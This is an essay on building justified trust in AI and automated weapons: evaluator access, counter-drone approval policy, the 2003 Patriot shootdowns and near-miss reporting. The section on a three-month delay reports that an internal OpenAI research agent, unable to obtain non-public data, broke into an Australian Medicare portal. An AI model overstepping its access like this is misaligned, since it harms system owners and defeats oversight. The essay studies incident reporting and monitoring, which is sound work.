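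In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported that month. Such evaluators could see problems and tests that a company leaves out of its published reports. But the company can decide what they see and what they may publish, and it can end a voluntary arrangement. Outside evaluators already work under such limits. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

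On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

| Arrangement | What decision-makers can learn | What still rests on the developer's word |
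|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's stated limits, and how it performs after sale | For most stand-alone uses, that it met the requirements before sale |
| Illinois audits | An outsider's view of the developer's practices | Any test results the auditor doesn't reproduce |
| Embedded evaluators | What outsiders saw during development | Anything the company doesn't show them or let them publish |
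| White House accord | Whether an auditor found the internal controls adequate, if the company publishes this | Whether the company keeps its promises |

All four focus on the developer, so none can show whether a system suits a particular hospital, bank or airbase. The person who authorises the use has to find that out locally.

### How fast to authorise

The committee's "field to learn" approach requires a certified team to test each system rigorously before users receive it. The committee thinks responsible use need not be slow, but until the Air Force has more experience with AI, it would favour a "more cautious—but not inherently lethargic" approach. Hegseth thinks the Pentagon's procedures are the bigger problem. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI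 and drone capabilities*.

The best argument for authorising a system quickly is that people also die while they wait for it. Suppose drone attacks kill two people a month at a base, and a new defence would prevent half of those deaths. Three more months of testing would mean three more deaths on average. Suppose also that the system may have a flaw that would kill 20 people before anyone understood what was wrong, and that the extra tests would certainly find it. The tests would be worth the delay only if the chance of such a flaw were above 15 per cent. If someone could stop the system after the flaw had killed two people, the tests would not be worth the delay on these figures, even if the flaw were certain to exist.

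Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memorandum he signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork is completed. In November, Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the counter-drone guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

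Parts of the memorandum fit the evidence on track records well. It bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, which avoids tests that would add very little. Officials must also use another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. This is riskier, because the same drone may threaten a remote desert base and one beside a civilian airport. Tests in the desert would show whether the weapon can hit the drone but reveal much less about whether it would avoid hitting an airliner.

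The memorandum also makes it harder to refuse a request. Anyone who rejects one must send a signed explanation to a central task force, and if an official takes more than 30 days to respond, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office. The department's announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, doesn't mention a similar duty to explain approvals. Approvals still require safety and legal reviews, and the memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to compromise safety. But an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve the weapon. Requiring a signed explanation for each approval too would remove that bias and give investigators something to examine after an accident.

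The best argument for caution is that officials may be unable to learn from mistakes in time. Gallego worries that fielding a system too hastily could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an enemy could deliberately provoke such accidents. The US military has already had accidents like these with highly automated weapons. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft. If an ally closed its bases after one accident, the loss could outweigh everything the weapon had achieved. If every base has the same software, one flaw could cause several accidents before anyone found it.

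Experience in the field is also harder to interpret than a test. In September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to speed up the use of autonomous systems. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat can expose faults that no test range would. But observers of an exercise know what every target was, whereas in combat a drone that destroys the wrong truck may be recorded as a success if nobody inspects the wreck. A unit may also use a weapon only a few times before the next version arrives.

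Testing could also become less independent. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to conduct its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Having buyers and testers in one organisation would mean problems found in tests were fixed faster, but it would also give the testers' superiors a reason to want good results.

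The two sides disagree more about facts than about principles. The facts are whether someone would notice a failure and whether they could stop the system before it did much harm, and both vary from one system to another. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link is a good candidate for early use if operators can see when it disrupts friendly radios and switch it off. A weapon that chooses its own targets beyond radio range is a poor candidate because its mistakes may go unnoticed and nobody can call it back.

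The airbase commander could start with an interim approval that requires an operator to confirm every shot. It would specify the software version, the airspace and an expiry date, and would end immediately if the system tried to fire at a friendly aircraft. During this period, the commander would learn how often the system picked the wrong target and how often the operator caught the mistake. But at 50 friendly flights a day, the system would have to go about 600 days without a wrong choice to support an error rate as low as one in 10,000 flights, so the commander would still need evidence from tests before letting it fire by itself.

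## What happens when the three levels do not share what they know?

An airbase commander can't set sensible limits for a weapon without hearing what testers found and what operators have seen since. At the 2022 National Academies workshop on justified confidence, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described how people should share this knowledge. Designers and testers should find out where a system fails, and change it so that the failures they can't prevent don't endanger its users. Operators should train until they understand the remaining limits, and use the system only where it is suitable. Commanders and policymakers should understand the risks of the systems they authorise. Scharre calls this well-calibrated trust, and expects the institution as a whole to make sure that everyone in the chain has the knowledge they need.

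He thinks the Pentagon already has effective procedures for building such trust, though it will have to adapt them to machine learning. The Army's experience with the Patriot missile system shows that the chain can break even with conventional software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the system for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

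Before the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, studies by Hawley and his colleagues indicated that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software couldn't handle ambiguous cases reliably. The Army's first instructions told crews not to use that mode, so at this stage the researchers' finding had reached the operators.

The Army had good reason to drop the rule in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Anecdotal reports described close calls in which the software misidentified friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't hit any. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and began to rely on the automatic mode more than the evidence warranted. It also cut crews' training and gave the work to less experienced soldiers.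 In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, but without success.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated how the Patriot missile system performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It judged the system's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

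The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot normally exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry linked the shootdown to a failure of this identification system. The ministry also pointed to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

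Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot couldn't fire until someone had checked again, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. Once the launchers were ready, Patriot fired automatically. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead. Its pilot, Nathan White, died. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. If so, the standby order, which was meant to prevent an accident, helped to cause this one.

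The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The Army had trained crews to trust the software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. The board also said that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", although people commonly assumed that air-defence systems routinely share what they detect. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 to improve Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

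Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the invasion, and Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. That rate understates the danger, because many of the flights never came near a battery. Of Patriot's 11 engagements, two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A commander who saw only the first figure might have called Patriot very safe, while an operator who knew the second would have had good reason to question every target for as long as time allowed.

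Hawley was writing 14 years later about his own warning, so his account should be read with some caution. The board's separate finding about the training exercises supports part of it, though the board also says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes. Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make with automation, but not how many or when. Such a warning is hard to weigh against missiles that may arrive tomorrow. Still, the Army gave crews less training when the warning was a good reason to give them more.

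### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, officials went from relying on Patriot too much to barely being able to use it. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so Hawley thinks this order took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

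A narrower rule would have been hard to write. A ban on automatic fire at aircraft, for example, wouldn't have saved the F-18, because Patriot had misidentified the jet as a missile. The board recommended fixing the identification system, connecting Patriot better to other air defences, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In tests of new software, the same kinds of mistake still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. By then everyone knew about the problem. The remaining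 obstacle was the Army's personnel system, which reporting alone could not fix.

### How a test result loses its conditions

It took the Army nearly twenty years to get from "don't use this against aircraft" to "trust the system". A test result can lose its conditions in a week if each person shortens it for the next. The chemical detector could go through something like this, with invented results:

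| Author | Statement | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | "Version 3 detected all 60 attacks in clear air and 7 of 10 in heavy smoke. We did not test it in snow or at sea." | Nothing important |
| Project manager | "Version 3 met the 95 per cent requirement, with some weakness in smoke." | The number of trials, the size of the weakness, snow and sea |
| Briefing officer | "The detector is 95 per cent reliable." | The version and the smoke |
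| Commander, to the troops | "The detector works." | Any chance of failure |

Nobody in the table has lied, but if half of all attacks came in heavy smoke, the detector would catch only about 85 per cent of attacks overall, even if it never missed one in clear air. It would miss three times as many as the briefing officer's figure implies. The overall rate could be even lower, because seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a detection rate in smoke as low as 35 per cent.

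Catherine Crawford of IBM, who helped to plan the National Academies workshop, suggested that some decision-makers might find a full range of possible results unhelpful or even unsettling. A commander probably doesn't need a probability curve for the detector, but does need to know that it performs worse in smoke. The commander could read a summary like this in a few seconds: "It caught all 60 attacks in clear air, missed three in ten in smoke, and is untested in snow and at sea." Testers should also see the final briefing before the commander does, since they are most likely to notice what is missing.

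*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, recommends certifying weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress have the same evidence about where a system can be trusted and how it is most likely to fail. This would shorten the route that evidence takes and make it harder for a middle manager to drop a condition, but it would not help with failures that appear only in use.

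### Getting failures back to the testers

Hawley compares the way the Pentagon develops weapons to a waterfall. Officials write the requirements, engineers build the system, testers test it and soldiers use it, and information flows only in that direction. Most of the serious evaluation happens just before a deadline, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything.

Crews in Iraq had information that people upstream could have used. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, said that operators were seeing incoming missiles that didn't exist, some of which turned out to be friendly American aircraft, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Each false track that didn't lead to a shot was a near miss. Suppose each of the roughly 60 batteries saw one in a month. Each crew might have dismissed it as a fluke, but anyone who had all 60 reports would have recognised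 a fault.

AI systems can collect some of this evidence automatically. The National Academies committee notes that some self-driving cars save their data when the AI and the driver disagree. This greatly reduces the data they must send back, which would help Air Force units in the field, because they often lack a fast connection. However, it misses every case where the driver and the AI make the same mistake, so engineers should also save a random sample.

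### Three months to report a breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the news took three months to reach the people responsible for AI safety. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents that the government gave parliament on 23 November:

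| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of old training and evaluation runs. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had then waited to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had also treated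 the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical staff. They sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where Services Australia found it about 36 hours later.

Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Its staff rated the incident "low" in impact, and the minister's briefing repeated the rating. For patients, the rating was probably right, since neither OpenAI nor the agency found evidence that the agent had reached personal records. But the incident was also important evidence of what an AI agent may do when it can't get the data it is looking for. The AI Safety Institute could have used this evidence, but the agency's security team was busy confirming and fixing the weakness and hadn't contacted the institute. An agency that ranks incidents only by the damage they do will be slow to pass on even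 the most informative near misses.

OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands what happened, and monitors models in real time during training. Kwon told the inquiry that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though it is a single case.

On 10 November, the Australian government published and accepted all 18 recommendations from its own rapid review but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, and the government doesn't plan to introduce a bill until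 2027, although headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) make compulsory reporting sound settled.

A deadline for reports would have solved only part of the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the 29 days would have become three, but the 54 days before the discovery would have stayed the same. Such a law could discourage companies from looking for breaches, since the deadline starts only when they discover one. Looking is also expensive, and OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its records for similar incidents. A law that requires companies to report breaches therefore also needs to require them to monitor their systems.

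### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

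The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the scheme because it has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because people choose what to report, the scheme is good at revealing new kinds of problem but can't show how common they are.

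Following some of the same logic, the Australian review also recommends that the government explore ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as protecting AI developers and others who disclose them.

At the National Academies workshop, Heather Frase proposed that the Pentagon keep a shared record of how AI systems perform in tests and after release, not only of incidents, so that each project could learn from the others. Staff would remove sensitive details so that people with different levels of security clearance could use it. She argued that the record would help make up for testers' lack of experience with AI.

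If five bases each try the same version of a system 60 times without a failure, pooling their records lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. This works only if the records include successes as well as failures and the bases are similar.

The AI Incident Database already provides a public record of AI failures, but it falls far short of what Frase has in mind. It lists both Patriot shootdowns, using press articles such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Its title for the Tornado incident attributes the missile to the US Air Force, although an Army battery fired it. More importantly, a database that relies on the press will include few near misses, and it can't show how many times a system worked.

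### What would have to differ for AI

Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit something, but people who use AI often don't notice a wrong answer, and Services Australia didn't notice that an agent had broken into its portal. A reporting scheme for AI therefore can't rely only on people to report problems. It would also need automatic reports from developers' logs, for instance whenever an agent tries to enter a system it has no permission to use.

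Reports about AI also go out of date faster than reports about airliners, because a company may replace a model within months, while an airliner may fly for decades with few major changes. Each report would have to identify the exact configuration, and analysts would have to work quickly. If they took a year to spot a pattern, nobody might be using the system any more. Because all copies of a model share its flaws, one well-documented report may be enough to justify a warning.

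Anonymity would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one was involved. Restricting how regulators may use a report would make more sense. Those restrictions should not let a company escape responsibility for serious harm just by reporting it, and aviation's exclusion of accidents from its protections is a reasonable model.

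Frase also proposed sorting AI systems into tiers by risk, as the FDA does with medical devices. Riskier systems would face more demanding tests and closer monitoring after approval. The tiers could also determine what operators have to report. A military unit with an automated weapon might report every false target, while an office might report a monthly sample of its AI assistant's mistakes.

The FDA's approach is hard to apply to general-purpose agents because the FDA classifies a device largely by its intended use, and such an agent can have thousands of uses. Most people would have put research into medical spending in the lowest tier, but the Medicare agent was dangerous because it had access to the internet and could break into a website. An agent's tier should therefore depend on what it can reach as well as on its task.
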